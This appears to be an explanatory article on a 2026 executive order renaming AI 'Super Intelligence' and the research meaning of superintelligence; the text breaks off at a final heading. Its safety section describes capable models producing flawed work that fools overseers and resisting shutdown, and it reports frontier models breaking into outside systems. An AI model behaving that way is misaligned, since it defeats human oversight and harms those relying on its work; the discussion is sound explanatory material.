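# Executive Order 14434 and the renaming of artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence"

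## From a speech at the United Nations to a signed order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29, 2026. Under the order, US federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The new label covers the same technology, since the order relies on the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had already put into federal law.

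On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build AI models, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses. The accord concerns how companies behave and is separate from the order, which governs the words officials use. But both titles contain the phrase "Super Intelligence", and much of the press covered them as a single event.

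Two terms from AI research come up in the arguments over the speech and the order. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build. The phrase was in federal policy before the renaming. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed in June 2026, has a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" that assigns work to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. Superintelligence, one word in lower case, is the researchers' term for a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Only the capitals and the space distinguish the government's label from the research term, so the two sound the same aloud. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, a database of Trump's public remarks, lists "Superintelligence" among the names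 and subjects in its index to his UN speech.

### The polls and the speech

The renaming began on Saturday, September 19, when Trump posted a poll on Truth Social, his social network, asking users to pick a replacement for "artificial intelligence", a term he called inaccurate and inelegant. *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence* (Morales, 2026) lists the three options as Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was not an option, though two of the three share its initials, SI.

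"Supreme" stayed in Trump's poll for a day. It angered some of his religious followers, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026), and he changed the poll on Sunday. The new choice was between "superior" and "extreme", according to *Trump mantiene encuesta sobre cambio de nombre de "inteligencia artificial"* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE carried by El Universal.

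On Tuesday, September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly in New York that US documents would from then on replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'", and that he hoped the world's documents would follow. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The renaming took up a small part of the speech, which lasted 37 minutes according to the Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Trump also defended the US-Israeli campaign against Iran and discussed Ukraine, the International Criminal Court, Venezuela, Cuba, Mexico and UN reform.

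The announcement is well established because independent accounts agree on its main phrases, but the exact wording of some remarks is less certain. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript that day and noticed that news outlets had transcribed some remarks differently. Stan's only source for "whoever wins super intelligence wins", a line often quoted afterwards, was Fox News.

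Along with the new name, Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, and he claimed a large American lead over China. He dismissed international oversight as a "globalist scheme", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also likened the warnings of AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change, as the news agency AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Less than a week earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had told senators that Congress had about a year to act on AI. Lance Ulanoff, a TechRadar columnist whom Stan cites, thought the refusal to regulate was the real message of the passage and the name a distraction from it.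 Ulanoff was right that the two arrived together, but the name may have been more than a distraction, since it became an executive order a week later.

### From the speech to the signing

Officials started to follow the speech even though it did not itself change any agency's paperwork. By September 24 the State Department was telling its diplomats to say "SI", according to Euronews' *'Artificial' is out* (2026). On September 23 Michael Kratsios, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, spoke for the United States at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. He argued that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* identifies him as director of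 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. Kratsios matters most to what happens next with the name because the order gives him 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress.

Trump also ran another poll on Truth Social, this time with the new name as an option. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with about 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which places the vote after the UN speech but gives no date. If that sequence is right, Trump had already announced the name to the General Assembly, so the vote can hardly have led him to it. *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) reported that Trump and the White House had asked the public about alternative names on both X and Truth Social before the speech, but "super" was not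 among the options that reporters recorded on Truth Social that weekend.

An open poll of a politician's own followers is also weak evidence of what the public wants. The poll did not offer "artificial" as an option, or any option for people who disliked the whole exercise. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the morning of Tuesday, September 29, Trump unveiled America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology. He then hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. He signed the order some hours after lunch, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House posted the text on the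 government's website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) at 5:17 p.m. Washington time, and an official summary, its *Fact Sheet* (2026), four minutes later.

The accord came out of the same gathering of executives. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Stanciuc mistook the accord's signature page for the second page of the order. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and companies have no part in making one. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) described the accord as separate from the order.

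*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day, and said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X the same day that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and credited Trump's leadership. Trump had not yet named an AI czar, a single official to lead on the subject, but was "very close" to doing so, according to a Deadline report quoted that evening in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

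### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written directive from the president that requires officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, an encyclopedia entry on one of Trump's earlier orders. The executive branch consists of the federal departments and agencies, such as the State Department and NASA. It does not include Congress, the courts, the states or private companies, so OpenAI, newspapers and state legislatures can all continue to call OpenAI's products AI.

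A second limit on the president's power over agencies is that an executive order cannot amend a law passed by Congress. Trump can tell an agency which words to put in a press release, but he cannot change the words "artificial intelligence" in federal law without Congress. Basu reported that Trump called on Congress to write the new terminology into law. An order is also easier to undo than a law, since a later president can revoke it with another order.

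Each executive order opens by citing the president's authority, usually with a standard phrase about the powers granted by the Constitution and the laws. The Office of the Federal Register then numbers the order in sequence and prints it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. For example, Trump signed the order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, and it appeared as number 14409 on pages 34565 to 34567 of the June 5 issue. Wiley Rein was citing the renaming order as 14434 by October 2, three days after Trump signed it.

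The official printed edition gives the public legal notice that an order exists and lets a court take judicial notice of the text, which means accepting it without further proof. Web copies do not have that status, even on the Register's own site, according to a notice above the Federal Register's online copy of an earlier Trump order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That order and the one from June both keep "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles. As Wiley Rein explained, the renaming applies to what agencies write from now on and leaves documents the government has already issued unchanged.

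### Two disputes

People disagree first about the name. Trump holds that "super" describes the technology more accurately than "artificial". But researchers already use "superintelligence" for something much narrower than the federal definition, which Wiley Rein summarises as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That includes plenty of modest software. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether readers take the label as a new name for the whole field or as a claim about how capable its best systems have become. The second reading also raises the factual question of how close today's frontier models are to superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Politico reported, in an account of the signing quoted by Political Wire, that Trump also had a political motive, which was to rebrand the technology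 amid calls to rein in its development.

The other dispute is about safety, and whether governments should accept voluntary promises from the companies that build frontier models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Basu, Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The signing followed a summer of security failures at AI companies, and that day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. For people who want binding rules, that record is a reason to doubt self-policing. The administration's reply is Vance's preference for working with the companies, although the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" and so does not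 rule them out.

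## The case for the new name

The official argument is that the old name misleads people about results that are real. In ordinary speech "artificial" often means "not real", as in artificial flowers, so someone who knows little about computers might think artificial intelligence only looks intelligent. But if a program translates a contract correctly, the client has a real translation, whatever anyone thinks about the program's mind. *UNGA*, an article by Nwafor (2026) in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the technology "is not fake" and is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful".

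Trump said the new name "sounds much better" and added, "Let's see if that goes." He didn't present this as a scientific finding. Earlier, when he launched his first poll on the name, he attributed the complaint about the old name to "many people", as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

In the order's opening section, the White House makes a more ambitious argument, based on what the systems can do. It says today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". In its account, they amplify human ingenuity and open up new kinds of creativity, so that Americans can do things in science and medicine that used to be impossible. It also argues that American developers have outgrown the old term, which is about 70 years old. Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, quotes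 the order's claim that present capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term first came into use. According to Stanciuc's paraphrase of the fact sheet, the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

The strongest argument for the new name is that the old one suggests imitation, which does undersell a system that helps a chemist find a molecule nobody had thought of. But the White House makes this argument about frontier systems and then applies the new name to everything in the statutory definition, including a good deal of software that only imitates or automates. The argument supports renaming the best systems more than it supports renaming the whole field.

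The remaining reason is national standing. Trump had already claimed a large lead over China at the UN. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that the order refers to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and that Trump described the United States as "the world leader in Super Intelligence". The White House's technology policy page, *Lead the World in SI*, uses the new term alongside promises to cut red tape and maintain American technological leadership.

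It is less clear how a name would help a country lead. Officials could reasonably hope that a confident name will attract investors and students, or that other governments will adopt the American term, as Trump hoped. Still, the United States built its lead while everyone called the technology AI, so the old name can't have held it back much.

### Where "artificial intelligence" came from

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, coined the name "artificial intelligence" and used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer research workshop, as Stanciuc notes. He wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, and they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work together for two months in 1956.

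The proposal gives the White House some support. It starts from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could "simulate" it, and simulation is close to the copying criticized in the fact sheet.

It also counts against the claim that today's systems far exceed what the founders envisioned. The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. AI companies are working on roughly the same goals in 2026. The founders were ambitious, but they badly misjudged how long the work would take, and thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

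The name "artificial intelligence" was itself a piece of branding, chosen to set the field apart and state its ambition. McCarthy chose it partly to avoid the existing alternatives. He and Shannon had been editing a book called *Automata Studies*, and its title had attracted papers on a narrow branch of mathematics when McCarthy wanted work on intelligence. Another candidate was "cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but that was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's term. McCarthy wrote later that he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2009), a history by a computer scientist who worked in the field from its early years, recounts these events.

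Some of McCarthy's colleagues disliked the term "artificial intelligence" from the start, for the same reason as Trump. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play draughts, complained that "artificial" made the work sound phony. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a working theorem-proving program to the Dartmouth workshop, kept calling their research "complex information processing" for years.

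Simon returned to the problem in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He wanted "artificial" to mean only "made by people", as in artificial light, which is real light. But the dictionary also linked the word to what is false or affected, which he took as a sign of how deeply people distrust their own products. "Simulation", another word his group had used, was no better, because it can also mean pretence. Simon concluded that the name was probably here to stay and that ridding it of its bad associations would be easier than replacing it.

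In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" might be a better name, because an artificial diamond is a fake, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond that someone manufactured. Another option was "machine intelligence", which Edinburgh University used in the name of a department in the 1960s.

This history makes Trump's complaint about "artificial" look reasonable, but it gives much less support to "super". "Synthetic" and "machine" both remove the suggestion of fakery without implying how good the intelligence is. "Super" also removes it, but adds a claim about quality that wasn't needed to address the complaint. The options in Trump's first poll all included such a claim, so the public never got to choose a name that fixed the problem without one.

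Any new name also has to replace a term that has been in use for decades. A Google Scholar search for "artificial intelligence" returns roughly 7,420,000 results, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a WIRED column about the order.

### Who welcomed the change

Enthusiasm for the name is hard to find outside government. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a WIRED column, the columnist thought that even the company leaders who signed the accord had meekly gone along with changing a word they had used obsessively for years, and that their silence let Trump claim their blessing.

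Their recorded remarks fit that account. After the White House lunch, Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies wanted to give people confidence that the technology works as intended, and Amodei said that everyone had to work together to "win safely". Both were talking about the accord, and neither gave a reason for preferring the new name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, still used the old name when he told the same reporters that being a leader "in AI" was the most important thing for national security.

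Some companies had reasons to be comfortable with the phrase. Meta put its AI work under a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and a government gives a firm free advertising when it calls the firm's products "super". These interests may explain why nobody in the room objected, but that is only an inference.

The only other sign of approval is the Truth Social vote, and Trump's followers had no option there to keep the old name.

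### Whether a label changes attitudes

The political premise behind the renaming is that people will feel differently about the technology if officials call it something else. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea and found that labels have effects.

Langer and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiments on names for AI, in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, a paper for CHI, the main academic conference on how people interact with computers. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they varied the term for systems that make or support decisions about people, which journalists and researchers variously call algorithms, computer programs or artificial intelligence. The term changed what participants believed about a system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated systems in use, including how much they trusted them. Langer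 and colleagues warned that people could therefore choose terms strategically to influence opinion.

That supports the general premise, but it is weak evidence about this particular name because "super intelligence" was not among the terms tested. The work also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many people have now used chatbots for years, and a name probably has less effect on someone who already knows the thing it refers to.

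More recent research suggests that the term "artificial intelligence" discourages shoppers. In *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed one group of American adults descriptions of products such as televisions that mentioned artificial intelligence, and another group descriptions that did not. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the product less, and the effect was larger for purchases that seemed risky. This is about the best evidence the administration could have cited, but the study compared mentioning AI with leaving it out. An agency that follows the order still mentions the technology, under a name that sounds more powerful, and people do not always trust a product more because it seems more powerful.

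A closer parallel comes from politics. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked a national sample of Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it "global warming" for half of them and "climate change" for the rest. Among Republicans, 60% accepted that "climate change" was real, but only 44% accepted that "global warming" was. Among Democrats, about 86% to 87% accepted it under either name. Part of the Republican gap may come from meaning, since "warming" specifies a direction and "change" does not. The same caution applies to replacing "artificial" with "super", because "super" adds a meaning that "artificial" lacks.

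A name can also lead people to judge a thing by their opinion of its sponsor. In a 2013 poll on the 2010 health care law, the broadcaster CNBC asked half of the Americans surveyed about "Obamacare" and half about the "Affordable Care Act". "Obamacare" drew more opposition (46% against 37%) and more support (29% against 22%), and fewer people were neutral or unsure about it. "Super Intelligence" doesn't contain Trump's name, but he announced it, promoted it and put it to a vote of his followers. If people come to associate the term with him, his supporters will most likely view the technology more favorably and his opponents less favorably, with little change in the average.

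None of these studies measured reactions to "Super Intelligence" itself, and no pollster seems to have published a proper comparison of the two names since the signing. A pollster could easily run one by asking a random half of a national sample the usual questions about AI, asking the other half the same questions with the new name, and comparing the answers on trust, fear and support for regulation. Until someone does that, the effect of the new name is unknown. "Super" might make the technology sound impressive, or like something that needs watching.

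### The image of an unpopular technology

The BBC took a similar view to Politico's, calling the order Trump's "latest rebranding move", according to Schwartz, who places it after the White House's efforts to rename the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario. Mills reports that Liam Lafferty, the founder of a company that makes software for home-service businesses, worried that the change would turn a governance problem into a branding exercise and draw attention away from accountability, privacy and security.

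The speech gives this reading considerable support, because Trump introduced the new name alongside his promise not to rein in the technology. Both critics and people inside the industry were pressing for controls. Kovac points out that Altman and Amodei had both recently called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology. A name that makes the technology sound admirable would obviously be useful to a president who wants to resist that pressure.

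Two things count against image as the whole explanation. First, the word "super" is unlikely to reassure people who fear that AI will become too powerful to control. Second, Trump also renamed the Gulf of Mexico, which had no image problem, so his liking for new names could account for much of this change without any plan to protect the AI industry. He could also have both motives, believing that "super" is more accurate and liking what it does for the technology's reputation.

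Trump knows that a change of name can look like an attempt to manage opinion, because he accused climate campaigners of exactly that in the same speech. He told the General Assembly that they had switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because the planet was cooling. The planet was in fact warming, and still is.

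## The objection that the word already means something else

On the evening of Trump's UN speech, Croxton (2026) objected in *'Super Intelligence'*, published on the military news site Defense One, that Trump was rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same objection the next day.

Someone could agree with Trump that "artificial" is a poor word, believe the White House chose the replacement in good faith, and still object that the replacement already meant something else. How serious the objection is depends on what the term meant before September 2026 and who relied on that meaning.

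### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

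Much of the later research on the safety of such machines is about that proviso. Good grew less confident that it would be met. He opened the 1965 essay by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the word's current meaning. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it slightly more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

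To meet this definition, a system must be better than people at nearly everything, and by a wide margin. Bostrom gave the example of Deep Fritz, a program that played chess better than any human but did not qualify because it could do nothing else. A system only slightly better than people at everything would not qualify either. Bostrom left open how anyone might build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

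In the book he described three forms that it could take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a copy of a human brain running on a computer at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities already work on this principle, but Bostrom did not think any of them came close to the required level.
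- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The comparison here is between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with more time, or more chimpanzees, would still not produce a theory of gravity.

Bostrom thought that a system with any one of these forms could eventually build the other two, so it might not matter much in the long run which came first. But the forms matter when deciding whether a particular system qualifies, because a very large group of fast but individually unremarkable programs could meet the definition.

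### General intelligence and skill at one task

People often confuse superintelligence with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of mental work. The boundary between the two is unclear partly because nobody has settled what AGI is. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved, while research papers from around the same time said it had not.

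*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven co-authors at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, rates systems on two scales. The first is performance, measured against skilled adults, and the second is generality, meaning whether a system handles a single task or a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Ordinary software such as a calculator is at level 0. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

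| Level | How well the system performs | Example at a narrow task | Example across many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | Better than at least half of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | Better than at least 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None in 2023 |
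| 4. Virtuoso | Better than at least 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both superhuman, but neither is a superintelligence. Morris and co-authors reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms everyone across the whole range of tasks. They expected that such a system might also do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts or communicating with animals.

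The level 5 standard is slightly easier to meet than Bostrom's, since a system that narrowly outperformed every human would reach it without "greatly" exceeding anyone. Researchers therefore disagree about where the line falls, but only at the top of the table. The federal label covers nearly the whole table, including Siri and Stockfish, because the statutory definition sets no minimum level of skill and does not require generality.

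### Why safety researchers want a separate word

A biased program for scoring loan applications can do serious harm, but its owner can find the bias by comparing its decisions with the applicants' records. The arguments about losing control of AI instead concern systems that understand their work better than their overseers do, and perhaps understand the overseers better than the overseers understand themselves.

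Developers shape today's models largely by checking their output. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of code that no engineer can follow, people can only reward what looks good to them, and a sufficiently capable model could learn to produce flawed work that looks good.

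The next step in the argument is that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. People would notice and defeat a weak system's attempts, but they might not if the system can out-plan everyone watching it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent public warning about this from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's company uses the word in its marketing, but here he was plainly using it in the researchers' sense.

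The separate word also marks out a separate research problem, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superintelligence to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human overseers and a much stronger one as the superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on the answers, including the mistakes, of a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up better than the weak model. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was still short of what it could do when trained on correct answers. The basic method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

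The result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that human supervision would still work for a system far above human level. The question it addresses belongs to alignment, the study of how to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. That question makes sense only for systems stronger than their supervisors. "How can people supervise Super Intelligence?" is a different and mostly much easier question, because the new term also covers systems such as spam filters, which people can supervise by checking the spam folder from time to time.

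Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the argument about control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give it, and that society has many ordinary ways of limiting that power. But critics need the distinction between AI and superintelligence as much as believers do, because it is hard to argue that superintelligence is less dangerous than people fear if the word also means mail-sorting software.

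### What already depends on the old meaning

The most prominent document to use the word is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In the preamble, they use the word to mean systems able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They distinguish these from innovative AI tools, which they say may bring great gains in health and prosperity.

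More than 800 people had signed by its release, and the list later passed 100,000 names. They included Hinton and another pioneer of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Many signatories came from outside the field and had little else in common politically. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The coalition was this broad partly because the demand was narrow. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or invests in chatbot companies, could sign without contradiction. Russell said the demand was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

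AI companies have also relied on the word to describe their plans. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three leaders of OpenAI, including Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord, suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and restrict the most capable projects. They also said that developers of models below a significant threshold should be free of this kind of regulation. If "superintelligence" had its federal meaning, the proposal would contradict itself by calling for international inspection of a class of software and then exempting most of that class.

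Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had left the year before to start Safe Superintelligence, a company named after its only intended product. The technology writer M.G. Siegler suspected that Sutskever added "Safe" because he expected others to take up the term "superintelligence".

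Siegler's account also suggests that "superintelligence" had no single clear meaning before Trump's order. After Meta created its Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg began promoting "personal superintelligence", which Siegler called a "splinter term" that changed the target. Zuckerberg said it would help people pursue their own goals and be better friends. A powerful assistant could do that without surpassing humanity at nearly all intellectual work. Companies had therefore begun to stretch the word for marketing well before the order, but they still used it for something beyond their existing products, a restriction that the order's definition removes.

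### Banning superintelligence until it is safe

The practical effect is easiest to see in a sentence of the kind that campaigners use, such as "Ban superintelligence until it is safe."

In the researchers' sense, the sentence would ban only systems like those Bostrom described. It would not cover spam filters, route planners, hospital software that reads X-rays, or chatbots less capable than those systems. "Until it is safe" would also have a fairly definite meaning, because developers would have to show that people could keep control of something smarter than themselves. Readers who disagreed about whether the ban was wise or enforceable would still be discussing the same proposal.

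Under the federal meaning of the term, the sentence would also ban spam filters, route planners and X-ray software. "Until it is safe" would no longer set a single condition, because a route planner and a chatbot can go wrong in different ways, and most people already consider the route planner safe. Almost nobody wants a ban this broad, but someone campaigning for the narrow ban could easily sound as if they did, and an opponent could attack the broad ban without addressing the narrow one.

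Politicians have started to distinguish superintelligence from other AI. In the first days of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella. The ban was meant for a smaller and more dangerous class of systems than the pause. If "superintelligence" is read as the federal label for all AI, the ban covers every system and makes the pause pointless.

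The ambiguity also affects boasts. A reader who knows the federal definition would take "The United States leads the world in Super Intelligence" as a claim about an industry, but someone who knows only the research term could think the country is ahead in building, or has already built, a machine that could outthink everyone else. A rival government would find that alarming. Translation makes this misreading more likely because it can remove the space and capitals that distinguish the two terms. Chinese has no capitals and puts no spaces between words, so the obvious translation of "Super Intelligence" is the same as the standard word for superintelligence. German and Spanish would normally write either term as one word.

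### Confusion and hype

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, would keep the word for its original purpose. According to Giella, Lieu predicted on X that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". His usage is looser than Bostrom's because it includes models that are only close to the bar, but it still depends on what a system can do.

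The academics AFP consulted study history and marketing rather than AI safety. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, said that "Super Intelligence" means "going beyond human intelligence", not just simulating it, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). Jean-Pierre Dubé, who teaches marketing at the University of Chicago, said that the new name "mischaracterises the technology" and thought it wishful to expect it to improve public opinion. His objection is close to Kline's, but he was judging the name as a brand, which is a risk for the seller if it promises too much.

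Other writers call the name hype. Amanda Caswell wrote in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* that people should expect evidence before accepting the upgrade. David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Obama, argued in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that the way people talk about AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice". Alex Cranz, in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"*, treated "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" as the same name change and called it a distraction from the "very human problems" with AI.

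These critics all dislike the label but wouldn't all agree on a remedy. Lieu wants to reserve "superintelligence" for systems that may be coming. Cranz's complaint applies to the researchers' use of the word too, which implies that it isn't worth protecting. The objection that the label is hype would be much weaker if the best systems turned out to fit it. The objection that it is confusing would still apply, because the federal label would also cover spam filters.

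### Whether context settles the meaning

The obvious reply to the confusion argument is that people cope with ambiguous words all the time. Few shoppers are confused by "organic" on a vegetable label, even though chemists use the word for carbon compounds. The order defines its term, the Statement's preamble explains what its signatories mean by theirs, and a careful lawyer would define whichever word a bill used.

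The label may also stay largely within government. Linehan (2026), in *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, argued that rebranding campaigns always matter less than how people choose to speak. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reported a YouGov poll from the week of the signing in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". If most people keep saying "AI", they will have little reason to use "superintelligence" for anything except the research idea.

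This reply works well for laws and contracts, which normally define their terms, but less well for headlines, slogans and poll questions, which have no room for definitions. The comparison with "organic" also understates the problem, because chemists and grocers rarely use the word when discussing the same thing, whereas officials and safety researchers are talking about the same industry and often the same companies. A listener who hears "Meta is working on superintelligence" can't tell from the context which meaning the speaker intends.

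Some journalists have already written Trump's two-word term as one word. Giella first reported that the order told agencies to write "SI or superintelligence", and only later explained that the industry uses one word and Trump two. Caswell's headline also uses one word. Both were writing specifically about the name change, so reporters in a hurry will probably confuse the spellings too.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes a passage of the order under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. A federal official who wanted to warn that AI could lead to superintelligence would therefore have to write that Super Intelligence could lead to superintelligence. A reader might work out what that means, but the earlier wording is clearer.

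### Whether the name draws attention to what is coming

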